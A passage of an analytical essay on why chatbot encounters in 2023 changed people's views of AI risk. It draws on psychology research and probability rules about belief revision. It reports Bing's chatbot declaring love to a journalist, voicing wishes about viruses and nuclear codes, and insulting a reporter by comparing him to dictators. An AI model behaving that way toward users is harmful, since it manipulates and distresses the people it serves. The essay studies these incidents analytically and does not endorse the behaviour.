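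Roose's leading questions explain the chatbot's list of wishes better than its declarations of love, which he had not asked for and tried to get away from. The length of the conversation may partly explain the declarations, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so one strange message makes another more likely. Roose guessed that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies might have made unhinged replies more likely.

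He had trouble sleeping that night, even though he had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots, knew that they predict words, and had rolled his eyes at Lemoine. He told readers that Bing could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out.

Roose also changed his mind about which dangers mattered. Before the conversation, he thought the biggest problem with chatbots was their factual errors. Afterwards he worried that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harm, and might eventually become capable of dangerous acts themselves. The last worry is the closest to the arguments of Bostrom and Russell, but Roose gave no probability for it. He wrote of "a foreboding feeling" that AI had crossed a threshold.

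Roose learned some real information about Microsoft's control of its chatbot. The company had released a product that behaved in ways it had not intended, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love. A reader of the column could learn the same things without using Bing. Roose also lost sleep, which is less likely to happen to someone reading his column, so it is better evidence for the claim that conversation affects people in a way that reading does not.

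Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had a similar reaction to a hostile conversation. According to a story from the American broadcaster NPR, carried by GBH (2023), Bing's replies compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien knew the chatbot could not think or feel, but he said that understanding the basics of how it works "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled".

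Roose and O'Brien became uneasy without concluding that the chatbot had a mind. Anthropomorphism may still have contributed to their unease, since a person can react to a program as though it were a person and correct themselves later. Roose's denial that the chatbot had a mind begins "In the light of day", and he also compared Sydney to a moody teenager trapped inside a search engine.

#### Microsoft's response

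Scott called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said its length and wide range might have contributed to the odd replies. He added that the further a user teases a model down a hallucinatory path, the further it gets from reality. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, described similar problems in sessions of fifteen or more questions. The model could become confused about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it. Roose's account fits this fairly well, since the list of wishes was the reply to his sixteenth message.

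In a later post, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to fifty turns a day. By the fifth turn of his conversation, Roose had got only as far as asking to see the chatbot's rules. Microsoft then raised the limit to six turns and wrote that it intended to raise it further. The limits made it harder for users to reach the behaviour Roose had seen, but the model may still have been capable of it.

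Few people could repeat Roose's experience. Bing's chat feature was open only to a limited group of testers at the time, and Microsoft's data showed that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages. Most people who were alarmed by Sydney must have read about it rather than used it. By 18 February, according to Mollman (2023), the new Bing's strangeness had surprised people in a way that its launch had not, and Roose's conversation was perhaps the most prominent example. His column may have worried far more people than the chatbot did directly.

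### Officials

None of the four American officials considered here said that talking to a chatbot had changed their view of how likely an AI catastrophe is. They are among the officials whose encounters with AI drew the most attention, and others may have had conversations they never described, so these cases can't show how government as a whole came to its views.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, used ChatGPT to write the first paragraph of his January 2023 New York Times article, "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." He had asked for an attention-grabbing opening to an article on why AI should be regulated, and ChatGPT produced a paragraph that imagined autonomous weapons roaming the streets. Lieu was surprised by how quickly and effectively it had made the case. But he also wrote that the paragraph reflected his own views, and his prompt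 already assumed that AI should be regulated. Heّ presented the exchange as a demonstration for his readers and did not name it as the source of his fear.

In a March 2023 post, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry and had done so, and that something was coming for which "we aren't ready". He did not mention any conversation with it. Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's longtime colleague, replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect. Murphy was partly right, in that the model learned chemistry from its training text without OpenAI's engineers writing rules of chemistry into it. But he was wrong to describe this as the model's decision, which is a form of mind attribution because it credits the model with agency.

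Murphy gave no source. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the harms of technology, had made a very similar claim about chemistry in a talk earlier that month, so he may have picked it up second-hand. If so, someone else's description of the machine both alarmed him and led him to see a mind in it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Voice-cloning software trained on his speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He pointed out that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin in his voice. The recording was meant to persuade other people, and Blumenthal did not say it had changed his own mind. Later in the hearing he reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine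 intelligence might threaten humanity's existence. Blumenthal then said his own biggest long-term nightmare was the effect on jobs.

#### President Biden

President Biden came closest to having a conversation with a chatbot. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, his science and technology adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT, according to Steven Levy's WIRED interview with her, excerpted in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Quartz reports that Biden's first prompt was about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his home state of Delaware. He and Prabhakar asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, and then to write a legal brief for the Supreme Court. He also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, in the Oval Office. The TIME profile *Arati Prabhakar* adds that they asked for a song, and that the president turned immediately to how the technology would be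 used. Prabhakar was giving a demonstration, although Biden supplied at least one of the questions.

Both magazines connect the demonstration with the executive order on AI that Biden signed seven months later, and TIME suggests that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar. The journalists based that judgement on an interview with Prabhakar, who gave the demonstration. Levy also writes that the need for faster regulation was already obvious by then and that someone had to show the president why. Biden's public position soon afterwards was mild. When reporters asked him in early April whether AI was dangerous, he said that it remained to be seen, and that it could be.

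The fullest account of what Biden saw comes from his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story co-written by the O'Brien whom Bing had insulted, quotes Reed as saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad poetry, and software that can turn three seconds of a person's voice into a fake conversation. Only the poetry sounds like the work of a chatbot, and it is unlikely to be what alarmed him. The worries that Boak and O'Brien trace to these demonstrations are about deception. Biden made labeling AI-generated content a priority, and he wanted to protect older Americans from callers who imitate a relative's voice.

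Biden had other reasons to act. Boak and O'Brien report that his science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and that he questioned technology executives and campaigners at several more. He also believed the government had dealt with social media too late, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. That requirement is relevant to more serious dangers than fraud, but nobody in the story attributes it to something Biden saw on a screen.

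At Camp David, Biden also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a sentient AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film, and that he was already alarmed by then. According to the Associated Press' *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023), Biden said before signing the order that AI was driving change at "warp speed". He also told the audience that he had watched a deepfake of himself and wondered when he had said those things.

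## The case that experience moves people where description does not

Bruce Reed's remark about Biden and *Mission: Impossible* resembles an example in *Availability*, where the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) wrote that many readers must have noticed that nuclear war seemed more likely after they watched a film in which one started by accident. Their research on availability is one of three lines of work that could explain why chatbots moved people when books had not. The other two are on vivid information and the choices people make after sampling outcomes for themselves.

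### Availability

People can usually judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, because common things are generally easier to recall. This goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words that begin with a given letter. For most of the letters, 105 people chose first place. The median guess for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

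Another experiment used recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to recall the names remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others. Of the 99 people asked instead whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

An AI catastrophe has no past cases to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people assess a unique event by trying to think of a story that leads from the present to the event. They judge the event likely if a compelling story comes to mind and very unlikely if none does. The paper proposed this idea but did not test it. The experiments all used questions with correct answers, and the example of the nuclear film relied on readers' own memories.

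The proposal fits Carlsmith's trouble with picturing "nano-bots". A person who can't imagine how software would hurt anyone may put the probability near zero, and Bing's messages about a virus and nuclear codes would have helped that person begin to imagine it. The proposal also fits the earlier lack of alarm. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers there seemed to think they needn't worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. The weak systems in Bengio's laboratory may have similarly limited the harm he thought he should worry about.

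But conversation has no special role in availability, which depends on how easily an example comes to mind. A film or a newspaper can provide an example as well as an encounter can. In Read the Sequences' *Availability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, recounts a 1978 study in which people thought homicide killed more people than suicide, although suicide killed twice as many. He writes that an obvious explanation is that people talk about murders more. Few of the participants can have witnessed a murder, so if talk is enough to distort a judgement this much, Roose's column should have affected its readers in much the same way as Bing affected Roose.

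Availability could also make people less worried. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for letters and recipes can easily recall hundreds of harmless examples.

### Vividness

A conversation might come to mind more easily than a book because it is more vivid. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid, concrete information influences people's inferences more than dull, abstract information does. Some experiments support this, including several cited in *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people use vivid information in decisions. In one, by Eugene Borgida and Nisbett, students choosing courses gave more weight to in-person comments from a few other students than to a summary of ratings from many.

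Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and found little support for a general vividness effect. The main exception was that individual case histories often influenced people's judgments more than statistics did. Even that is hard to interpret, because a story about one patient differs from a table of figures in more ways than vividness.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and Explaining Vividness Effects in Attitudinal Judgments*, noted that marketing practitioners commonly believe vivid messages are more persuasive. Some experiments had supported this belief, but others had found that vividness made a message less persuasive or made no difference. Kisielius and Sternthal proposed that the result depends on whether the information that comes to a person's mind is favourable to the message. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they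 used the same idea to explain why experimenters so often found no effect. Blondé and Girandola still described the effects as elusive in the title of their 2016 meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

On Kisielius and Sternthal's account, a vivid chat could easily make someone less worried about AI. If the chatbot makes a silly mistake, the user may think of other silly mistakes computers make. Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT in this way, when he went looking for its failures.

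Research on vivid messages doesn't settle whether a conversation has a special effect, since a vivid message is still a description. But it does mean that nobody can assume a chat changed minds because it was vivid. That explanation is also suspect because it sounds so natural. If even marketing professionals assume that vividness persuades, it is the sort of plausible cause that Nisbett and Wilson would expect a researcher to pick when looking back on a change of mind.

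### Learning from samples

Research on the description–experience gap comes closer to the claim about chatbots, because it compares people who read about a risk with people who find out about the same risk for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities on a screen. The other half learned about the options by pressing two buttons, each of which drew a random outcome from one of the options. Pressing was free, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

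There were six problems, and each student faced three of them. Four of the problems set a gamble against a certain result:

| Options (in points) | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4, or win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance to win 32, or win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance to lose 4, or lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
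| 10% chance to lose 32, or lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The problem most like a disaster offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, since it lost 3.2 points (0.10 × 32). Most students who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who had sampled it took it. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and students who sampled chose as if they were less likely.

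One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each button. The probability of never seeing an outcome that has probability p in n draws is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome has a 10% chance and each person draws seven times, about 48% of people would never see it (0.9⁷ = 0.478). Another 37% would see it exactly once (7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.372), or in 14% of their draws. The remaining 15% would see it at least twice. The average frequency across all these people is still 10%, although none of them sees it exactly 10% of the time.

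In the problem with a 10% chance to win 32, the median student drew seven times from the gamble, and 18 of the 25 students (72%) never saw the prize. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of missing a 10% outcome. The students' rate was probably higher partly because some drew fewer times than others, and someone who draws only three times misses such an outcome 73% of the time.

Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half, the payoffs in the second half predicted 75% of the final choices and those in the first half predicted 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to have come up recently, so the greater weight on recent draws further reduces its influence.

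#### The later evidence

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found a gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, which was much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

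The cause of this gap is disputed, and the dispute matters for chatbots too. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, explain that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that the gap comes from sampling error. On that view, people who sample choose differently because the frequencies they see differ from those in the written description. An accurate written report of the same seven draws should then affect their choices as much as experiencing the draws.

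Wulff and colleagues tested this by selecting trials in which the outcomes people drew came close to the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough of these trials. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap, but experience seems to have some effect of its own, still mostly leading people to give rare outcomes less weight than readers do. Attempts to measure the weights directly have produced conflicting results, with 12 analyses finding that people who sample give rare outcomes too little weight and 14 finding that they give them too much.

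### The climate comparison

Elke Weber, a psychologist who worked on the 2004 experiment, used this research to explain why climate scientists were much more alarmed than the public. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) writes that suffering bad consequences personally, usually more than once, is more effective at making people feel at risk than thinking about statistics from experts. When a person's feelings and analysis disagree, she argues, the feelings usually have more influence.

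Serious effects of climate change were still rare in many regions, so personal experience gave most people little reason for alarm. Climate scientists were different because some had seen the changes in the Arctic or the Pacific islands, and their training led them to rely more on analysis. When Bengio first read Russell's book, he was in much the same position as the public was with climate change.

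Personal experience is also an unreliable guide to the climate. Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, points out that slow changes in average conditions are hard to detect and track from personal experience. People seem to rely on it anyway. Ye Li, Eric Johnson and Lisa Zaval reported in 2011 that people who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more in global warming, and were more concerned about it, than people who thought the day was colder than usual. One day's temperature is almost no evidence about the climate, so experience appears to have changed people's beliefs here without giving them much reason to change.

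The comparison with AI is limited because a hostile message from Bing is not a small example of human extinction in the way that a heatwave is a small example of what climate scientists predict. Weber notes that even a serious hurricane would raise concern about global warming only if the public blamed it on warming. Similarly, a chatbot user needs some reason to connect a strange or impressive reply with what future machines might do, and in 2023 that reason would usually have come from something they had read or heard.

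Weber's theory is also mainly about worry, which can change without any change in a person's estimate of the risk. She reports a study in which Argentine farmers rated their worries in two versions of a farming exercise, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about the climate but less about politics, even though the political risk was the same. She suggests that people may have a limited capacity for worry. A person frightened by a chatbot might therefore worry more about AI and less about pandemics without revising a probability for either. So her theory explains Roose's sleepless night better than it explains Bengio's new timeline.

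Descriptions can frighten people as well. Weber reviews research in which people judged dozens of hazards, many known to them mainly from the media. Hazards that seemed catastrophic and uncontrollable, such as nuclear reactor accidents, scored high on dread. A separate scale measured how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed. Superintelligence as Bostrom describes it would presumably score high on both, so it is a little surprising that his account left so many readers unmoved.

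Distance in time may partly explain why description does not move people. Weber cites work by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman suggesting that people think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. The abstract version carries less emotion. Someone who thought superintelligence was a century away could accept every step of Bostrom's argument and feel almost nothing.

### What a chatbot user has sampled

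The students at the Technion sampled the same gambles that they later played, but nobody has sampled an AI catastrophe. The closest a chatbot user could come is to use chatbots many times and see whether anything terrible happened. Almost always nothing would, so the research on sampling predicts that people who learn about AI this way will become complacent.

A long run of harmless chats is weak evidence of safety, as an invented case shows. A user thinks it equally likely that each chat carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm and that chats carry no chance of harm at all. She then has 500 harmless chats. If the first view is right, a run like that has a probability of 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.95. If the second is right, it is certain. Her credence in the first view should therefore become:

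0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 0.49

It has fallen from 50% to 49%. But if she learns as the students did, she will probably feel much safer than that, because the harm has never happened to her. She learns even less from her chats about the catastrophe that Bostrom and Russell describe, which would come from machines far more capable than the ones she has used.

Weber and her colleagues use vaccination as an example. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, and some of them refuse it. Doctors know the same figure, but they also remember many vaccinations that went well, and few of them have seen a seizure. By analogy, people who read *Superintelligence* should have been frightened, and engineers who worked with language models every day should have been calm. Weber also reports that familiarity with a hazard makes it seem less risky, and she uses this to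 explain why technical experts worry much less about nuclear power than the public does. The reason may instead be that the experts know more about reactors. Still, even by Bengio's generous guess, most machine-learning researchers were not paying attention to existential risk in 2023, so the prediction is roughly right about them.

#### People who meet the rare outcome

The theory makes a different prediction for people who see the rare outcome. Weber writes that unlikely events cause less concern than they should on average, but more than they should when they occur. Roose, who had liked Bing until his unusually long conversation with it, is a good example.

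Alarm of this sort ought to fade. In the kind of learning that Weber describes, people keep updating an overall impression and give recent events more weight. A simple version of the rule is:

new impression = old impression + a × (latest outcome − old impression)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the latest outcome counts. Suppose a is 0.2 and a user rates danger from 0 to 10, starting at 0. One terrifying chat, rated 10, raises the impression to 2. After ten harmless chats, each rated 0, it falls to 2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, but under any version of the rule, ordinary use gradually reduces the fear. Bengio's concern grew instead, partly because he kept reading about the subject.

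#### Experience of what machines can do

A chat is much better evidence about AI's capabilities than about the risk of catastrophe. Someone who is sure that no program can explain a new joke can be proved wrong by seeing one do it once or twice, but no number of harmless chats can prove that AI is safe. Experience can therefore change a person's mind about capability quickly, and with good reason if the test was fair. This fits what Bengio and Hinton say about language and jokes, and could explain why people started to expect human-level AI sooner.

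Trying a chatbot may have moved people because it let them check part of what they had read, which would not require any special psychology of experience. The students who read the odds had no obvious reason to doubt them, but people who read about AI before 2022 were reading predictions, often from authors with strong opinions, and could reasonably suspect exaggeration. If being able to check was what moved them, a trustworthy report of the same tests might have moved them almost as far. GPT-4's bar exam results were a report of this kind, though they came from the company selling the product.

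The most defensible version of the case is therefore that using a chatbot convinced some people that very capable machines were close, which made an argument they had already read seem urgent. Trope and Liberman's work suggests why this urgency might be emotional as well as logical, since a danger five years away is easier to picture than one a century away.

Unlike the simple claim that chatting causes alarm, this version also implies that chatbots should have raised estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe mainly among people who already accepted, or soon came to accept, that very capable machines would be hard to control. Someone who had never heard that argument could be just as astonished by GPT-4 and conclude only that it would be very useful at work.

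## The case that the gut caught up with the evidence

Joe Carlsmith already largely expected machines to become very capable and hard to control, so he should have had little to learn from a chatbot. The new models shook him anyway, and he decided that he had been wrong to be calm before.

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. By the time of ChatGPT, he expected language models to keep improving fast. He knew about scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power, and he had no theory of why the trend would stop. When he tried one of the new models, it did roughly what he would have predicted. Yet he reacted strongly, and he describes the reaction in phrases such as "oh, actually" and "real deal".

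Carlsmith distinguishes his gut, which reacted, from his head, which had made the predictions. He had once treated his gut's lack of reaction to AI as a reason to doubt the argument. He now thinks his gut had not responded to information he already had. A colleague, Trevor Levin, suggested calling it "noticing your non-confusion" when a person feels surprised by something they had expected all along.

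Carlsmith's clearest example is about whether we live in a simulation, which has little to do with danger. He had been wondering about this when, in April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 artificial agents that lived in a setting like the computer game *The Sims* and organised a Valentine's Day party. A picture of their town made it feel more likely to him that we live in a simulation too. But the picture gave him almost no new information, because a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it.

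Bengio reported a similar split between accepting Russell's argument and digesting it. But ChatGPT's command of language surprised him, which gave him an ordinary reason to change his mind that Carlsmith mostly lacked.

### What a credence implies about later credences

Carlsmith supports his diagnosis with a rule of probability. Suppose a person is about to learn exactly one of several things, E₁ to Eₙ, and will revise her credence in a hypothesis H accordingly. Her present credence is:

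P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(H | Eₙ)

Here P(H | E₁) is her credence in H given E₁, which is also the credence she will have if she learns E₁ and reasons well. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the credences she might end up with, each weighted by its probability, so her present credence must equal her expected future credence.

This still allows a rational person to predict which way her mind will probably change, though people sometimes think it doesn't. In Carlsmith's counterexample, someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. The small chance of a large fall, to 0%, balances the large chance of a small rise.

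He applies the rule to GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly intelligent. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if she ignores her gut feelings when she imagines a frighteningly intelligent GPT-6, she may guess that she would put the chance at only 20%, which makes her estimate today 18%. When the model arrives and turns out as she expected, she jumps to 50%, and nothing she has learned explains the difference between 20% and 50%.

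A bookmaker could in principle exploit her. Today she would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is frighteningly intelligent. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her at that point. When the time comes she values it at $50 and has to part with it for $30. (Nobody could collect on this particular ticket, but the inconsistency is the same.)

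#### How far a credence can rise

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Take someone at 1%, and let q be her probability of ever reaching 10%. Imagine that she stops revising her credence as soon as it gets there. She then ends at 10% or more with probability q, and otherwise ends somewhere that can't be below zero. The average must still be 1%, so 0.10 × q can't exceed 0.01, and q is at most 10%. In general:

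chance that a credence ever rises k-fold ≤ 1/k

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give an extreme case in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*: a person who reasons well can go from 5% confidence to certainty at most 5% of the time.

There is no matching limit on falls for someone who starts at a low probability. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that someone at 10% could have a 60% chance of dropping to 5%, if they also have a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. People who are nearly sure of catastrophe do face a limit on falls, because their credence in survival is very low. Someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

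A version of the limit for single pieces of evidence is more useful for judging reactions to chatbots. The probability that H and E are both true can't be greater than the probability of H, so:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If a person thought a piece of evidence was 50% likely, seeing it can at most double her credence in a claim, and if she thought it was 5% likely, the increase can be at most twentyfold. Dana, the invented engineer, went from 1% to 10% after GPT-4 completed a programming task. That jump was consistent only if she had given GPT-4's success a probability of 10% or less. She probably had, because she had sincerely expected no machine to manage the task before 2040.

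Carlsmith applies the limit to an estimate by David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of AI risk, who put the chance of catastrophe at one in five million. Anyone who moves from that number to 1% has raised their estimate by a factor of 50,000. If the quality of a new model caused the increase, they should beforehand have put the chance of a model that good at less than one in 50,000. Hardly any sceptic was that sure progress would stop. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the bigger disagreement.

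### When a rise is to be expected

Some people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should still expect to become more worried. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a certain kind of AI arrives, and that the risk is then 10%. If the AI has a 20% chance of arriving, the overall risk is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. The estimate later rises to 10% if the AI arrives and falls to 0% if it doesn't. The fivefold rise is legitimate, and its probability of one in five is the maximum under the limit.

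As the AI becomes more likely to arrive, the rise becomes more predictable but also smaller:

| Chance that the AI arrives | Estimate now | Estimate if it arrives | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 5 times |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| 80% | 8% | 10% | 1.25 times |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% | 1.05 times |

The third row has the same numbers as an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They should expect to see no sign, and their estimated chance of dying should then rise slightly, from 8% to 10%. If it jumps to 50% instead, the missing sign can't explain the jump, because they already expected to see none.

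The example works only if the passengers can't hear how big the waterfall is until they are close to it. If they could hear this from farther away, those who think it is probably small should expect the sounds to reassure them. Similarly, a person who thinks AI will probably turn out safe should usually expect reassuring evidence along the way, such as progress in understanding how the models work inside. Carlsmith leaves open how much of the evidence about AI will come early. He also recalls someone in 2018 who would accept experiments as grounds for concern but only abstract argument as grounds for comfort. The rule does not allow this, because if threatening messages from Bing raise an estimate, their absence would have had to lower it.

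#### Many people at once

In early 2023 a large number of people became more worried within a few months, which could happen even if all of them were reasoning well. Suppose a thousand people are all in the position of the table's first row. When the AI arrives, they each raise their estimate from 2% to 10%. The average estimate rises fivefold, and nobody has made a mistake. If the AI had not arrived, they would all have lowered their estimates to zero.

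The rule concerns the average over everything that might have happened, but only one outcome occurred. A thousand people watching the same surprise are closer to one observation than to a thousand. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin use data covering nearly 300 different events to test whether forecasters are rational, but there is only one history of AI to study.

Repeated rises are more suspicious. If the same people double their estimates at three model releases in a row, their estimates have risen eightfold, and at the start they should have given that at most a 12.5% chance. This could happen even to people who reason well. A better sign of trouble in an individual is a large rise together with a sincere claim not to have been surprised, since the two are hard to reconcile. Carlsmith noticed this combination in himself, though mainly in his feelings.

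Infrequent revisions can also make a reasonable change look sudden. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that someone who follows AI closely might reasonably shift by a percentage point in most weeks. But people work out a new number only occasionally. Someone who did so in 2019 and again after trying ChatGPT would record more than three years of evidence as a single jump, and might well credit the chatbot with the whole change.

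### Which reaction was the mistake

If a person jumps from 20% to 50% after seeing exactly what she expected, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but the rule doesn't determine which. Carlsmith would have her start with 42%. A critic could tell her to keep the 18% and ignore her alarm when GPT-6 arrives, which would be equally consistent.

Carlsmith sees the difficulty and illustrates it with a fear of flying. A man who knows he will think a crash is likely once he boards should not raise his estimate of the risk now. So the argument also needs the premise that people's reactions up close are more reliable than their judgements from a distance.

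Philosophers have studied this premise as Reflection, a principle Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires people to treat their future selves as experts. Someone who learns that she will later have a credence of r in a claim should have that credence now. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that this holds only for someone who is certain that she will learn true things and respond to them correctly. In one counterexample, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, but knowing that they will take it gives them no reason to believe this now.

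Another of the counterexamples is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but Persi is so eloquent that he will leave you certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right, and a 5% chance that he is guessing and wrong. Your credence ought to be 95%, and you will be at 100%. Briggs's general rule is to subtract the expected excess:

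credence now, given a later credence of r = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed what the evidence will support. For Persi it is 5 percentage points.

The same correction applies to the GPT-6 example. Suppose the woman expects to be at 50% after talking to the model, but thinks 15 points would come from its fluent manner. She should use 35% in her calculation, so her estimate today becomes 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10%, or 30%. Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and his critics could be described as being about the size of D. Carlsmith thinks it is small for AI, while someone who thinks chatbots produce an illusion of mind would say it is large.

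Carlsmith has two main reasons for trusting his later self. The first is that it will have seen more, which is a good reason whenever the extra experience contains evidence. He also thinks some things have to be realised as well as believed. He grants that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. This seems a better argument for caring more about a catastrophe than for thinking one more likely, since the soldier's knowledge doesn't change the count.

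His best support comes from a mistake in his numbers. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply that if such AI were built, the risk would be 5/65, or about 8%. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He more than doubled his estimate soon after the report.

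So he found that error by comparing two of his own numbers and imagining a future situation, probably before ChatGPT existed. His case supports the view that his earlier calm was a mistake, but it is a poor example of a conversation raising someone's estimate. The chatbot seems to have changed how he felt about a number he had already corrected. The mathematics applies to credences, so it doesn't limit how much his feelings could predictably change. A person can be certain that a tiger will frighten her more in the room than on the page without breaking any rule of probability.

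There is also some evidence that people revise their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin measure how far a person's beliefs move by squaring each change and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the person's credence, which makes it greatest at 50%. For someone who reasons well, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Among more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about world events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% greater than it should have been. This is a reason not to assume that a big revision is overdue. But the forecasters had been asked to follow those events, and the result may not apply to a risk that people have stopped thinking about because they place it in the distant future.

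### What the user learns by choosing the questions

A conversation can also give someone evidence that a report can't, because the user decides what to ask. A reader sees replies that someone else has picked. Companies publish the ones that make their products look good, and critics share the ones that make those products look foolish.

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong, able to answer 90% of some class of hard questions, or weak, able to answer only 10%. The company publishes one impressive answer. If it tried 50 questions and chose the best result, even a weak model would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of answering at least one correctly. The published answer is almost as likely from a weak model as from a strong one, so the reader's confidence that the model is strong barely rises above 50%.

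Now the reader thinks up one question of her own and the model answers it. The strong model would do this 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time. Her credence in the strong model should go from 50% to:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A question she has just invented is also unlikely to appear with its answer in the model's training text. Hinton's pun about Fox News had this advantage. An independent examiner who sets new questions and reports every result could provide the same protection.

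The protection disappears if the user selects which answers to share. Someone who tries 20 questions and tells her friends about the most astonishing answer is being selective in the same way the company was. Users who choose their own questions can also ask leading ones. *Updating for Externalists*, a paper on how people should revise their credences, describes a kind of deliberate self-delusion in which someone runs an experiment that is guaranteed to raise her credence in a claim whether or not it is true. Lemoine's questions to LaMDA came close to this.

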